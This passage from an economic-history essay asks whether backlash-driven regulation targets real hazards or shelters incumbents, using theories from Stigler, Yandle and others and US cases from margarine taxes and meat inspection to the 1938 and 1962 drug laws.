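# Does regulation born of public backlash against a technology target real risks or protect incumbents?

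## How to tell a safety rule from a protective one

Governments regulate technologies through taxes, bans, licences, labels and technical standards, and lawmakers usually defend these rules as protection against a hazard. Many of the rules follow a backlash, which is broad public opposition strong enough that politicians respond to it. The same rules can also shelter an incumbent, meaning a business or occupation with an established market position. Butter producers, for instance, stood to gain from laws against margarine whether or not margarine harmed anyone. Economists and political scientists have argued for more than fifty years about which of these purposes regulation mainly serves.

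A rule can serve both safety and incumbents. The US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 to make banks safer. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes the economist Sam Peltzman's point that the reforms' administrative costs also led many smaller banks to leave the business.

A rule can also serve neither safety nor incumbents. The economist Andrei Shleifer gives an example in an essay for Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022), *George Stigler 50 Years Later*. US drug regulators paused Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine after seven cases of blood clotting in about seven million doses. Shleifer expected the pause to cause tens of thousands of extra infections, and he saw no sign that a competitor was behind it. His explanation was that officials suffer when a few patients die from a product they allowed, but not when many people fall ill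 because it was unavailable.

### Where rules come from

For most of the twentieth century, economists followed Arthur Cecil Pigou in seeing regulation as the work of a benevolent planner who corrects market failures, such as factory smoke that harms neighbours or dangers that sellers know about but buyers cannot see. This public-interest theory still has good defenders, including Shleifer, who argues that before regulation American markets did not clean up air or water by themselves, and that injured people often lost in court to companies with better lawyers.

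The Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), proposed nearly the opposite: that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation, and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. His argument starts from the state's power to compel, which no company has. An industry could use its influence to get cash from the state, but the cash would attract newcomers who would take a share, so it does better to have the state keep them out. Voters rarely stop this, because each of them loses so little. Stigler put the cost of America's oil import quotas at $5 billion a year or more, or roughly $25 a person. That was too little to make the scheme worth studying for an ordinary voter, while the refiners had good reason to study it closely.

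Stigler's main evidence came from truck regulation. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, and railroads, which were losing short-haul freight to them, wanted strict limits. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. He found looser limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail haul was long (trucks were weak competitors over long distances) and where the highways were good. These three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

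The road-quality factor fits poorly with the thesis. Heavy trucks damage poor roads, and Stigler included road quality to represent public concern about that damage, though he acknowledged that good roads might instead result from heavy truck use. On a straightforward reading, the rule in his classic case served both the railroads and the public.

Regulatory capture is now the usual name for what Stigler described, in which a rule or an agency is steered toward the interests of particular firms and away from the public's. Stigler never used the phrase in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. His theory has a gap that is important for backlash laws. Peltzman, a friendly critic, observes in the volume by Lancieri and colleagues that industries often fight new regulation. They resisted the consumer reforms of the early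 1900s, the labour reforms of the 1930s and the environmental and safety laws of the 1970s. Once the laws passed, the same industries were heavily involved in deciding how agencies applied them. Peltzman's account suggests looking for capture more in the years after a law passes than in the vote that creates it.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle explained how public-spirited and selfish support for a regulation can combine. He had joined a US government council in 1976 to review costly regulations, and found that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in getting rid of the rules. He named the pattern after laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked them because they removed legal competition for one day a week.

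Sixteen years later, Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that a rule's details usually determine who profits from it. Bootleggers gain from a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, but they would never back a ban on drinking it. His modern example is the 1977 clean-air law, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install expensive scrubbers to clean its smoke, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did eastern producers of dirty, high-sulfur coal, because the law removed much of the advantage of cleaner western coal.

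Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* notes that Yandle's 1983 account leaves out voters, and describes them as the most important group that anger motivates. In a backlash, voters supply the pressure to act, but if Stigler is right about how little they study the issues, they will seldom read the clauses that decide who profits. Yandle has since extended his theory to AI companies that ask for licensing, in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a similar charge.

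### How an equal cost favours large firms

A company can profit from a rule it didn't write. Suppose a new safety law requires every maker of a device to run a testing programme that costs $1 million a year, whatever the maker's size.

- A small maker that sells 100,000 devices a year pays $10 per device.
- A large maker that sells 10 million pays 10 cents per device.

If each device earned its maker $5 before the law, the small maker now loses $5 on every sale and closes. The large maker still earns $4.90 per device, but it is $1 million worse off and may well complain. The closed firms' customers look for another supplier. Once the large maker has gained 200,000 extra sales, as many as two small rivals used to make, it has earned its $1 million back. Any sales beyond that leave it richer than it was without the law, even if it never raises its price.

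A tax of $1 per device would not have this effect, because both makers would pay the same amount on each sale. A model described in ProMarket, an economics publication, similarly predicts that large firms will lobby for tougher rules when the rules mainly raise fixed costs, which do not grow with output.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, analyzed the general case, in which a firm gains from a burden because it weighs more on competitors than on the firm itself. They compared this with the older strategy of selling at a loss until a competitor goes bankrupt. A firm that raises rivals' costs gives up no profit in the meantime and can benefit even if the rivals survive. They noted that a compulsory product standard may shut rivals out at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

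Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones. A burden pays the dominant firm if it lifts the market price by more than it lifts that firm's own average cost. At the dominant firm's existing output, the price rises by

*m* ÷ [1 + *d* ÷ ((1 − *s*) × *r*)]

where *m* is the amount the burden adds to the small firms' cost of making one more unit, and *s* is the dominant firm's share of the market. The other two terms measure responses to a 1 percent price rise: *d* is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases, and *r* the percentage by which small firms expand their output. Take a dominant firm with half the market, *d* of 0.5 and *r* of 2. A rule that adds $3 to the small firms' costs then raises the price by $2, and the dominant firm comes out ahead if its own average cost goes up by less than that. Where buyers can easily switch to something else, *d* is large, the price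 hardly moves and the strategy fails.

Yandle describes the timber company Weyerhaeuser in roughly this position. In the early 1990s, rules to protect the northern spotted owl restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its land and more than five million acres of federal forest. Lumber prices rose sharply, and the company's profit for one quarter was 81 percent higher than a year earlier.

Across the US economy, mid-sized firms seem to bear a heavier compliance burden than small ones. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, used job records from about 1.2 million workplaces to estimate the share of its wage bill each firm spent on following rules between 2002 and 2014. The share was highest at firms with around 500 employees, 47 percent above that of the smallest firms and 18 percent above that of the largest. Exemptions appear to shield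 the smallest firms, while the largest save money by giving the work to specialists. The estimates leave out the one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up systems to follow them, which newcomers face.

Singla (2023), in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, found that in US data from 1970 to 2018, higher regulatory costs lowered sales, employment and profitability at small firms and raised all three at large ones. Even so, an industry with fewer and larger firms may be easier to keep safe. Basu and Dixit argue that a government can monitor a few big companies more cheaply than many small ones, and can impose penalties that a small company could not pay.

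### Established rivals and leading firms

"Incumbent" can mean two kinds of business, which often want opposite things. One is an established rival that sells the older product or service the new technology threatens, as railroads did when trucks appeared. The other is a leading firm within the new technology itself, like a large trucking company.

An established rival gains when the whole new industry shrinks, so it favours bans, special taxes and limits that make the new product less useful. A leading firm in the new industry would lose from all of these. It gains when the industry keeps selling but has fewer sellers, so it favours licences, approval procedures and standards it already meets. It also favours tougher limits for new plants than for old ones, and grandfather clauses, which excuse existing operators from a new requirement. Yandle calls these last two clues that bootleggers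 are at work. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, adds that the first companies in a market can lobby for standards built around their own technical approach. Later entrants then copy that approach to be safe, and nobody tries the alternatives.

The difference shows up in sales figures. If total sales of the new technology fall and the old product recovers, the rule helped the old product's makers. If total sales hold steady but fewer firms share them, that suggests the rule helped the new technology's leading firms. A very strict licence can help both groups, which may be why firms in the same industry so often disagree about such licences.

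### The four-question test

In most cases, you can tell a safety rule from a protective one by asking whether the hazard was real, whether the rule reduced it, who gained commercially, and what risks the rule created elsewhere.

None of them concerns what the rule's supporters wanted. Stigler thought that researchers should work out the true purpose of a law from its effects. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist writing in the same volume as Peltzman, shows why this fails. A perfectly impartial regulator knows more about a company with a long record than about a new one, and will therefore trust it more readily. The older company ends up with a lasting advantage that nobody designed. There is some statistical support for keeping the two matters apart. If concentrated industries routinely bought regulation, they should have more of it, yet the Mercatus Center's *Industry Size and Regulation*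 reports no significant link across US states between the number of restrictions on an industry and the share of its workers in the largest firms. (A count of restrictions is a blunt measure, since one well-placed clause can be worth more than a hundred others.)

A lobby's support doesn't show that a rule is useless. Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, points out that a company may want competitors to adopt a safety feature it already provides, and that the public may still be better off when they do. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on its costs and benefits, regardless of who asked for it. Good intentions don't show that a rule is useful, either. The environmental groups that supported the scrubber law presumably meant well, but it still made plants with clean coal buy equipment meant for dirty coal.

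Later science is usually the best guide to whether a hazard was real and how large it was, though hindsight can be unfair to lawmakers who acted on a reasonable suspicion. During a backlash, the evidence tends to be thin, and interested parties supply much of it. Even regulators under no pressure may have heard only part of the truth, which Sunstein calls "epistemic capture."

To judge whether a rule reduced the hazard, researchers compare the harm before and after, or compare places with and without the rule. A before-and-after comparison misleads when the harm was already declining. If injuries fall 10 percent in a state that passes a law, and 8 percent over the same years in similar states that do not, the law probably accounts for about 2 percentage points of the drop. It also matters whether anyone enforced the law. Carpenter and his co-author David Moss describe "corrosive" capture,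 in which an industry profits because an agency waters down a rule that lawmakers meant seriously. In that case incumbents gain because the rule is weak, and a stricter version would have served the public better.

Prices, market shares and the entry of new firms show who gained from a regulation. A US federal board controlled airline routes between states but not within them, and flights between states cost much more per mile. The board did not let a single new major airline start up between its creation in 1938 and 1971, when Stigler was writing. The number of licensed interstate trucking and bus operators fell from 20,788 in 1945 to 15,923 in 1959, even though truck freight was growing fast.

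The last question is whether the rule replaces one hazard with another by pushing people toward an alternative, which is called risk substitution. This harm is the easiest to miss because it tends to appear in products the rule doesn't cover. Yandle's example is the catalytic converter, which American carmakers fitted to cut exhaust fumes. It worked only with unleaded petrol. Leaded petrol was cheaper, so some drivers used it, ruined their converters and, by his account, put out more pollution than cars with slightly modified engines would have. He gave no figures, and he compared the rule with a better one. A rule can be worse than that alternative and still be a large improvement on no rule at all.

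## Food: the margarine tax of 1886 and the federal laws of 1906

In 1886 margarine became the first domestic food that the US federal government regulated. The French chemist Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès had invented it in the late 1860s, hoping to win a prize from Napoleon III. He made it from beef fat and milk. American slaughterhouses had plenty of beef fat to sell, and in the 1870s margarine cost less than half as much as butter, according to AIER, a free-market research institute. It soon became popular with working-class families.

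### Margarine and the dairy farmers

Dairy farmers, margarine's established rivals, made two complaints. The first, that dishonest sellers passed margarine off as butter, was true. Law and Libecap (2006), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, report that chemists of the period found margarine mixed into butter. The second complaint, that margarine was filthy and dangerous, had little basis. Farmers called it a "midnight assassin" full of mould, hair and bits of worm, but Law and Libecap found hardly any evidence that manufactured foods were poisoning people on a large scale.

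The campaign against margarine was a narrow backlash. It came from dairy organizations, which could speak for many rural voters, while demand for margarine kept growing.

*I Can't Believe It's Not Oleomargarine*, Lee's post for the US National Archives, describes the law Congress passed in 1886. It taxed margarine at 2 cents a pound, or 15 cents if it was imported. Manufacturers also had to pay $600 a year, wholesalers $480 and retailers $48. Manufacturers had to pack margarine in new wooden tubs of at least ten pounds, each with an official notice. The tax authorities got a chemist and a microscopist to help catch cheats. The same law let butter makers add colouring. Dairymen had long dyed their pale winter butter to look like the best June butter, as Reason's *The milk man cometh, and the Constitution goeth* points out.

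The per-pound tax protected dairy farmers from competition with margarine, and the yearly fees gave large margarine dealers an advantage over small ones. A grocer who sold 500 pounds of margarine a year paid nearly 10 cents a pound in fees, while one who sold 10,000 pounds paid about half a cent.

Many states went further. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Minnesota's Margarine Battles, 1885–1975* describes one of the most determined. Minnesota banned margarine in 1885, but the federal law overrode the ban by treating margarine as a legal product. In 1891 the state ordered makers to colour it pink. Hardly anyone wanted pink margarine, and sales stopped until the US Supreme Court struck down such laws in 1898. By then 26 states had restricted yellow margarine, according to Zócalo Public Square's *When the Government Decided the Spread on Your Toast Should Be Pink*. In 1902 Congress raised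 the tax on yellow margarine to 10 cents a pound and cut the tax on white margarine to a quarter of a cent. Manufacturers began selling white margarine with a packet of dye, which customers kneaded in at home.

Labels alone would not have stopped all the fraud, though margarine makers said that strict labelling made deception impossible. A grocer could scoop a pound of margarine out of a labelled tub and sell it as butter, and a restaurant could serve it without a label. Labelling rules needed inspectors, and Law and Libecap note that only half of the states with pure food laws assigned enforcement to a particular agency. A colour rule has the advantage that customers can enforce it themselves, because they can see whether a spread is white or yellow.

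That is a fair argument for a colour rule, but not for the taxes. The 1886 tax fell on honestly labelled margarine as well as on fakes. In 1933 Minnesota put a ten-cent tax on white margarine, which buyers were unlikely to mistake for butter. A high tax also made fraud more profitable, because a seller who passed yellow margarine off as butter avoided the tax and collected the price of butter. Labels and regular inspection, perhaps with a colour rule, would probably have prevented most of the deception at a much lower cost to buyers.

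A comparison with Canada also suggests that health was not the main concern. Dupré (1999), in *If It's Yellow, It Must Be Butter*, found that Canadian policy was even stricter than American policy and lasted longer. Canada banned margarine for most of the period from 1886 to 1949, and Quebec did not allow butter-coloured margarine until 2008. Margarine was no more dangerous in Canada, so health risks can't explain the difference. Dupré looks for an explanation in interest groups' pressure on governments. The American repeal fits this approach. By the time Congress dropped the federal tax in 1950, much of the country's margarine contained vegetable oil from American farms, and farmers had become divided over the tax. The last state taxes, in Minnesota and North Dakota, expired in 1975.

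The margarine laws do badly on the four-question test. They responded to real fraud, but also to an unfounded health scare. The colour rules probably made fraud harder, while the taxes made it more profitable. Dairy farmers gained at the expense of poor families. In Minneapolis and St. Paul in 1916, the best margarine cost 26 cents a pound and the best butter 40 cents, so an extra ten-cent tax would have wiped out most of the saving. The laws also created a black market. A company in Newfoundland, then a separate British colony, made margarine from whale, seal and fish oil, and smugglers sold it in Canada for half the price of butter, with no chance for the Canadian government to inspect it.

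### The meat inspection law of 1891

In the 1880s, the Chicago companies Armour, Swift and Morris transformed the meat trade by slaughtering cattle in Chicago and sending the beef east in refrigerated railcars, which was much cheaper than sending live animals. Retail meat prices fell by 6 to 8 percent a year between 1883 and 1889, according to *Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024). Eastern butchers lost customers, and ranchers accused the packers of holding down the price of cattle.

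The butchers claimed that Chicago beef was diseased. In 1889 they asked twenty state legislatures to require that inspectors see animals before slaughter, which would have kept out any beef that arrived as a carcass.

The packers also lost foreign markets between 1879 and 1881, when Germany and other European countries banned American pork. These countries cited diseases including trichinosis, which people catch from a parasitic worm in undercooked pork. American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882. At first the packers were wary of federal inspection, because asking for it would look like an admission that their meat was unsafe. They changed their minds when they saw that a government stamp could reopen foreign markets and that taxpayers might pay for it. Under the law of 1891, the government paid for inspection. The law required inspection before and after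 slaughter for exported meat and, in Newman's account, made it available for meat that crossed state lines.

Libecap (1991), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, argues that commercial rivalry explains the 1891 law and that danger to American consumers was not a principal reason for it. He links the law to the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, the first federal law against monopolies, and sees both as responses to the fears of local slaughterhouses and farmers who were losing ground to the Chicago packers.

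Olmstead and Rhode, two other economic historians, answered him directly in *The "Tuberculous Cattle Trust"* (2004). They point to a House committee report of December 1890 that listed six diseases and parasites in meat as threats to human health. Veterinarians had also been calling for inspection for years. The disagreement about 1891 is smaller than it looks, though, because their *U.S. Animal Disease Policies and Human Health Debates* (2024) describes foreign markets as the law's main aim and domestic safety as its second.

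The packers benefited from the law. Inspectors spent most of their time at the largest plants, and the stamp let those plants charge slightly more. Exports recovered from $59 million in 1889 to $114 million in 1900. The number of slaughtering and packing firms nationwide fell from 1,367 to 1,080 over roughly the same period, though there was also a severe depression that decade.

The packers had not expected to bear the loss when an inspector condemned a carcass. Newman, who is generally on their side, reports that they secretly sold some of the condemned meat to Americans until Congress set penalties in 1895. This is a clear case of risk substitution, because a law that protected foreign buyers pushed bad meat onto the home market. It also counts against Libecap's argument that the large packers had invested too much in their businesses to risk selling diseased meat.

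### *The Jungle* and the meat law of 1906

Upton Sinclair, a socialist writer, published his novel *The Jungle* as a book in February 1906. He mainly wanted readers to be angry about how the Chicago packers treated immigrant workers, but they were much more upset by his descriptions of spoiled meat rubbed with soda to remove the smell, mouldy sausage sent back from Europe, and "potted chicken" with no chicken in it. By one estimate more than a million people had read the book by the end of the year, and meat sales fell.

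Some of Sinclair's claims were false or exaggerated. The Agriculture Department investigated and found no evidence for his claim that the packers were turning poisoned rats into food, and it accused him of wilfully ignoring the clean plants. President Theodore Roosevelt kept that report to himself and sent two officials of his own, who described rotten wooden tables and workers spitting on floors where meat lay. Newman dismisses the pair as critics of big business with no experience of the trade. But the department had reason to be defensive, because its inspectors had been working in those plants for fifteen years.

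Senator Albert Beveridge of Indiana wrote a bill that required inspection of all meat sold abroad or across state lines, let the Agriculture Department set standards of cleanliness, and made the packers pay for the inspectors. The Senate passed it in May. The packers saw that Congress would pass some law, so they concentrated on its terms. Their allies ran the House Committee on Agriculture and wrote a new version of the bill with help from two packing executives, Louis Swift and Thomas Wilson.

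Wilson told the committee that the government could have as many inspectors as it wanted, "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also wanted the rules to cover smaller packers, who then avoided the losses from condemned animals. Public anger made an inspection law hard to stop, but it had much less influence over who would pay for it. The Senate gave way in June, and the final law kept compulsory inspection and the cleanliness standards at the taxpayer's expense. Peltzman's observation about industries that fight a new rule and then help to run it applies here, except that the packers started shaping the law before it passed.

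The best evidence of how dangerous the meat was comes from what inspectors found once the law was in force. Between 1906 and 1916 they held back 1.26 million cattle for tuberculosis, or 1.8 percent of those they examined, according to Olmstead and Rhode. They let most of these carcasses be sold after workers had cut away the infected parts. Another 288,000 were so badly diseased that the packers had to boil them down for fertilizer, as they did with more than 500,000 hogs. Before federal inspection, much of such meat had reached the public.

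Cattle tuberculosis also infected people, and children were the most vulnerable. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that it killed about 15,000 Americans a year around 1917, which they regard as a low estimate. Most victims caught the disease from milk, so meat inspection dealt with only a small share of these deaths. Atkins, in *The Glasgow case*, a history of the same problem in Britain, notes that well-cooked meat from infected cattle was less dangerous than raw milk. The packers and their defenders were therefore partly right when they emphasized cooking.

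A separate campaign that began in 1917 eventually brought bovine tuberculosis under control. *An Impossible Undertaking* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2004) describes how veterinarians tested cattle on farms across the country and ordered the slaughter of 3.8 million animals, while cities switched to pasteurized milk. By 1940 new human cases of bovine tuberculosis had become rare. The eradication programme saved farmers and meat packers alone at least ten times what it cost.

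Newman argues that the big Chicago packers gained most from federal meat inspection because it hurt their smaller competitors. The number of packers selling across state lines fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. Small plants had to rebuild to meet the cleanliness standards, while the big Chicago plants needed fewer changes. The department also refused inspectors to plants it thought too small to justify the expense, and a plant without an inspector could not sell outside its own state. Free inspection made refusals more likely because the department's budget was limited. If the packers had paid, as Beveridge wanted, the department would have had less reason to turn small plants away, although many of them might have struggled to afford the charge.

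Armour's yearly profits rose from 6 percent of its net worth in 1906 to more than 9 percent in 1910. Newman also cites an industry estimate that the law added three to five cents to the price of a pound of meat, or about a quarter of the total. That estimate may be unreliable, because it came from businesses that were complaining about the law, and a livestock shortage was already pushing prices up before 1906.

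The large packers' gains did not last. Their share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60 percent in 1908 to 69 percent in 1919, helped by heavy wartime orders, but fell to 58 percent by 1929 as refrigerated trucks let slaughterhouses move closer to farms.

This evidence does not show that the law was a fraud, because a useful inspection law would also have raised costs most for small packers and protected the reputations of large ones, as Law (2024) notes in *Understanding the Rise of Regulation during the Progressive Era*, a survey of the research. Scholars on both sides have leanings on regulation. Newman is a fellow of the Mises Institute, a libertarian organization, and Lamoreaux and Coclanis (2019), in *Roundtable Review*, call Olmstead and Rhode's later book on the inspection bureau "unabashedly upbeat" about government regulation. The condemned carcasses still suggest that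 the danger was real. Newman replies that cooking made most of such meat safe and that better refrigeration would have reduced the danger in time. Both claims may be true, but future refrigeration would not have helped people buying meat in 1906.

The 1906 meat inspection law probably created two new risks. Many of the packers that gave up interstate trade could keep selling within their own states, where Olmstead and Rhode report that inspection was often weaker, so some of the worst meat may have been sold there. The federal stamp may also have made buyers think pork was safer than it was. The inspection bureau had begun to give up its microscope tests for trichinosis in 1902. In *The First Line of Defense*, Olmstead (2009) considers the bureau's handling of that disease its main blunder.

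State programmes to contain tuberculosis in dairy cattle helped to spread it, because only some states tested for the disease. Dealers bought suspect animals cheaply and sold them where nobody tested. Olmstead and Rhode follow one Illinois dealer, James Dorsey, whose cattle carried the disease to an estimated 10,000 places among the nation's dairy herds.

### The Pure Food and Drugs Act

Congress passed a second law in June 1906, which banned the interstate sale of adulterated or falsely labelled food and medicine. Supporters had been trying to pass a similar law since about 1890. The problem was real, since studies from the 1880s and 1890s had found watered milk, cottonseed oil in "pure" lard, and chemical preservatives not listed on labels. The evidence that these additions made people ill was weaker, and doctors openly disagreed about preservatives such as borax.

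Rival trades had blocked the earlier bills because each wanted a law that would hurt its competitors. Corn and hog farmers backed a bill against adulterated lard in 1892, and cottonseed oil producers stopped it in the House. Makers of two kinds of baking powder accused each other of selling poison, and by 1900 any wording was sure to offend one side. Distillers of straight whiskey wanted labels that would expose their cheaper competitors, the blenders, who said such labels would reveal trade secrets. Makers of patent medicines, branded remedies that anyone could buy without seeing a doctor, fought every bill that covered them, and newspapers helped them because part of their own income came from medicine advertising.

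In the autumn of 1905 the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams showed in a series for *Collier's* magazine that many patent medicines contained large amounts of alcohol or opiates. Harvey Wiley, the head of the Agriculture Department's Bureau of Chemistry, gave campaigners analyses of the medicines. He had a stake in the outcome, since his bureau would enforce the law. Women's groups sent Congress large numbers of petitions, and *The Jungle* added to the pressure a few months later.

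Law and Libecap tested three explanations for why the law finally passed. The two familiar ones were public interest and capture by producers. The third was that bureaucrats seeking bigger budgets and journalists seeking more readers had stirred up the public.

They compared two votes in the Senate. The first, in March 1903, was on whether to take up a bill very similar to the one that later became law, and about 32 percent of the senators in their data voted yes. The second, on February 21, 1906, was on the bill that became law, and 71 percent voted yes. For each vote, they estimated how the industries and reform groups in a senator's state affected the chance of a yes vote, controlling for the senator's party and general views on economic policy.

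Producers had the most influence on the Senate's 1903 vote. Senators from states with a large patent-medicine industry or with whiskey blenders tended to vote no. Those from states that produced straight whiskey were about 40 percentage points more likely to vote yes than similar senators elsewhere. The strength of reform groups made no clear difference. Law and Libecap measured it partly by the dues each state's residents paid to the Woman's Christian Temperance Union.

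By 1906 the medicine makers and blenders no longer had a statistically clear effect. Straight whiskey's effect was almost as large as before, and the temperance union's strength now had a large effect too. The coalition was close to a literal case of "bootleggers and Baptists", since it put Kentucky distillers on the same side as the country's leading opponents of drink.

Law and Libecap conclude that all three explanations have some support. Producers shaped the sides, consumers supplied new votes, and the press seems to have brought the consumers in. The press's role is the least certain, because the evidence comes from only two votes, and the first was only about whether to consider a bill. Roosevelt was also pressing his party to support the law by 1906, so newspapers and magazines may not deserve all the credit. Because the second vote took place in the month that *The Jungle* came out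 as a book, the results probably reflect anger about medicines more than anger about meat. Law and Libecap also acknowledge that they cannot tell from the figures whether journalists informed voters or frightened them.

The study found that the producers who had pushed for the Pure Food and Drugs Act did not gain as they had expected. Wiley tried to favour straight whiskey and foods without preservatives, but he resigned amid controversy, and his successors were career officials with no close ties to those industries. The law created few barriers to new firms. The companies that benefited most received technical advice and certificates of quality from the bureau, and most of them had not lobbied for the law.

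Consumers did better with food than with medicine. Many foods improved, largely because manufacturers benefited from working with the bureau. Patent-medicine makers had no such incentive, and the bureau was too small to beat them in court. In 1912 Congress made these cases even harder to win by requiring the bureau to prove that a seller had intended to deceive. The products that had made the public angriest stayed on sale much as before. The law may even have made buyers too trusting, if they assumed that the government had checked the claims on the bottle.

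Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act, the four questions therefore have different answers for food and medicine. The act reduced a real problem of deception in food with little harm to competition, but it did much less about the greater danger in medicine. Law and Libecap suggest that the one lasting winner may have been the Bureau of Chemistry, which became the Food and Drug Administration. Its gains were limited, however, because it stayed small and weak until Congress passed a stronger drug law in 1938.

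## Medicines: the drug laws of 1938 and 1962

In 1937 a Tennessee company began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of the new antibacterial drug sulfanilamide. The company dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze, and did not test the mixture for safety. People took the elixir for illnesses ranging from sore throats to gonorrhoea, and 71 adults and 34 children died, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Government inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons the company had made.

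The 1906 act did not require companies to test a medicine or get permission before selling it. Ballentine writes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981) that Congress had settled most of its disputes over a stronger law by 1937, but the bill had stalled. The deaths revived the bill, and the public outcry also changed its provisions on medicines. Theodore Ellenbogen, a government lawyer who drafted later drug bills, recalled in the National Library of Medicine's *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974) that the section on new drugs was added "almost accidentally".

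Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of June 1938, a company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency did not object in time, approval was automatic. Most accounts give the limit as 60 days, but the research review *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry* (Danzon and Keuffel, 2014) gives 180. The company did not have to show that the drug worked.

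### Kefauver's campaign against drug prices

The next big reform began as an attack on drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, who ran a subcommittee on monopoly, turned to prescription drugs after looking at the steel industry. Congressman Morris Udall reported some of the findings to voters in a newsletter, *Thalidomide* (1962). A tablet of prednisolone, an arthritis drug, cost 1.6 cents to make and 29.8 cents to buy. A hundred tablets of a related drug, prednisone, cost $1.75 under its generic name and $17.90 under a heavily advertised brand name.

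Kefauver's main remedy was to weaken patents. A drug's inventor would have had exclusive rights for three years instead of 17, and would then have had to let other companies make the drug for a fee (compulsory licensing). He also wanted labels to show the generic name as prominently as the brand name, so that doctors and patients could look for the cheapest version.

Kefauver's bill also required companies to prove that a drug worked. Ellenbogen said that officials in his own department, which oversaw the FDA, were already considering this requirement, and that Kefauver adopted it when they mentioned it at his hearings, though Ellenbogen had some reason to credit his colleagues. The requirement suited a campaign about prices because patients were wasting money on useless drugs.

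By April 1962, well before the public became angry, a group of senators had set aside the plan for compulsory licensing of drug patents for further study. In *Letter to Senator Eastland on Pending Legislation Relating to Drug Marketing*, Kennedy (1962) hoped that this would not delay the rest of the bill. He also asked for the power to withdraw a drug if there was substantial doubt about its safety or effectiveness. Even without the patent plan, the bill made little progress until the summer.

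### Thalidomide and the amendments of 1962

A German company, Chemie Grünenthal, had introduced the sedative thalidomide in the late 1950s. It was sold in 46 countries, and many women took it for morning sickness. According to *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*, a history of the drug, it was marketed as completely safe until its ban in November 1961. It caused severe malformations in unborn children. Udall's newsletter counted several hundred affected babies in Europe, but *Celebrating a Public Health Milestone*, by Hamburg, a later FDA commissioner, shows that the true number was in the thousands.

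The United States escaped most of this because Frances Kelsey, a doctor at the FDA, used the 1938 act to keep thalidomide off general sale. But the act still let companies give experimental drugs to doctors without telling the FDA. The American manufacturer had legally supplied thalidomide to 1,248 doctors, who gave it to more than 15,000 women.

Both houses of Congress passed the Drug Amendments of 1962 unanimously, and Kennedy signed them in October. The table compares the two laws at each stage of a drug's life.

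| Stage | 1938 act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on people | A company could send an experimental drug to doctors without notifying the FDA | A company first had to give the FDA its animal results and its plan for human tests, and the FDA could stop the tests |
| Evidence before sale | Safety | Safety and effectiveness |
| If the FDA did nothing | Approval was automatic | The drug stayed off the market |
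| Advertising to doctors | The Federal Trade Commission policed it | The FDA took over, and advertisements had to warn of side effects |
| After sale | To remove a drug, the FDA had to prove danger in a long legal procedure | The FDA could order a drug off the market on evidence that it was unsafe or ineffective |

Proposals for government approval of AI models before release often cite this system. They borrow its burden of proof, under which the developer must show that a product is safe before selling it, rather than the government having to show that it is dangerous.

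The controls on testing were a direct response to thalidomide, and Time's *Medicine* (1962) reported that animal tests would have to include pregnant animals. The requirement to prove effectiveness had much less to do with the disaster. Thalidomide worked well as a sedative and against nausea, so it might have passed such a test easily.

Kefauver got much of what he wanted on safety and information, but very little on prices. Thalidomide was a good reason to require more testing, but not to shorten patents. The law kept the requirements for proof of effectiveness and for generic names, although these had to be only half as large as the brand name. Kefauver had wanted federal licences for manufacturers, but the law only required them to register their factories and accept an inspection at least every two years. It left out the three-year limit on exclusive patents. *Senate Approves Drug Safety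 Bill*, a newspaper article on the Senate vote, reported that Kefauver also failed to win a provision to push prices down.

### Peltzman's case against the amendments

After 1962, American companies introduced far fewer new chemical entities, which are compounds never before sold as medicines. Sam Peltzman counted about 42 a year in 1951–62 and about 16 a year in 1963–70. In a 1973 study, he argued that the amendments had caused the whole decline and left patients worse off.

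Grabowski's *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (1976) explains how Peltzman estimated the effect of the 1962 amendments on the number of new drugs. Peltzman assumed that companies develop more drugs when they expect a larger market. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he worked out how the number of new drugs had followed prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then projected this relationship forward to estimate how many drugs would have appeared without the amendments, and attributed the shortfall to them.

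The shortfall would be no loss if the missing drugs were useless. To test this, Peltzman looked at whether new drugs lost market share over time, as they should if doctors stop prescribing drugs that they see don't work. He also looked at ratings by hospitals, state welfare agencies and the American Medical Association. Both methods suggested that at most about 10 percent of the new drugs before 1962 were ineffective, and the expert ratings suggested that the share was about the same afterwards.

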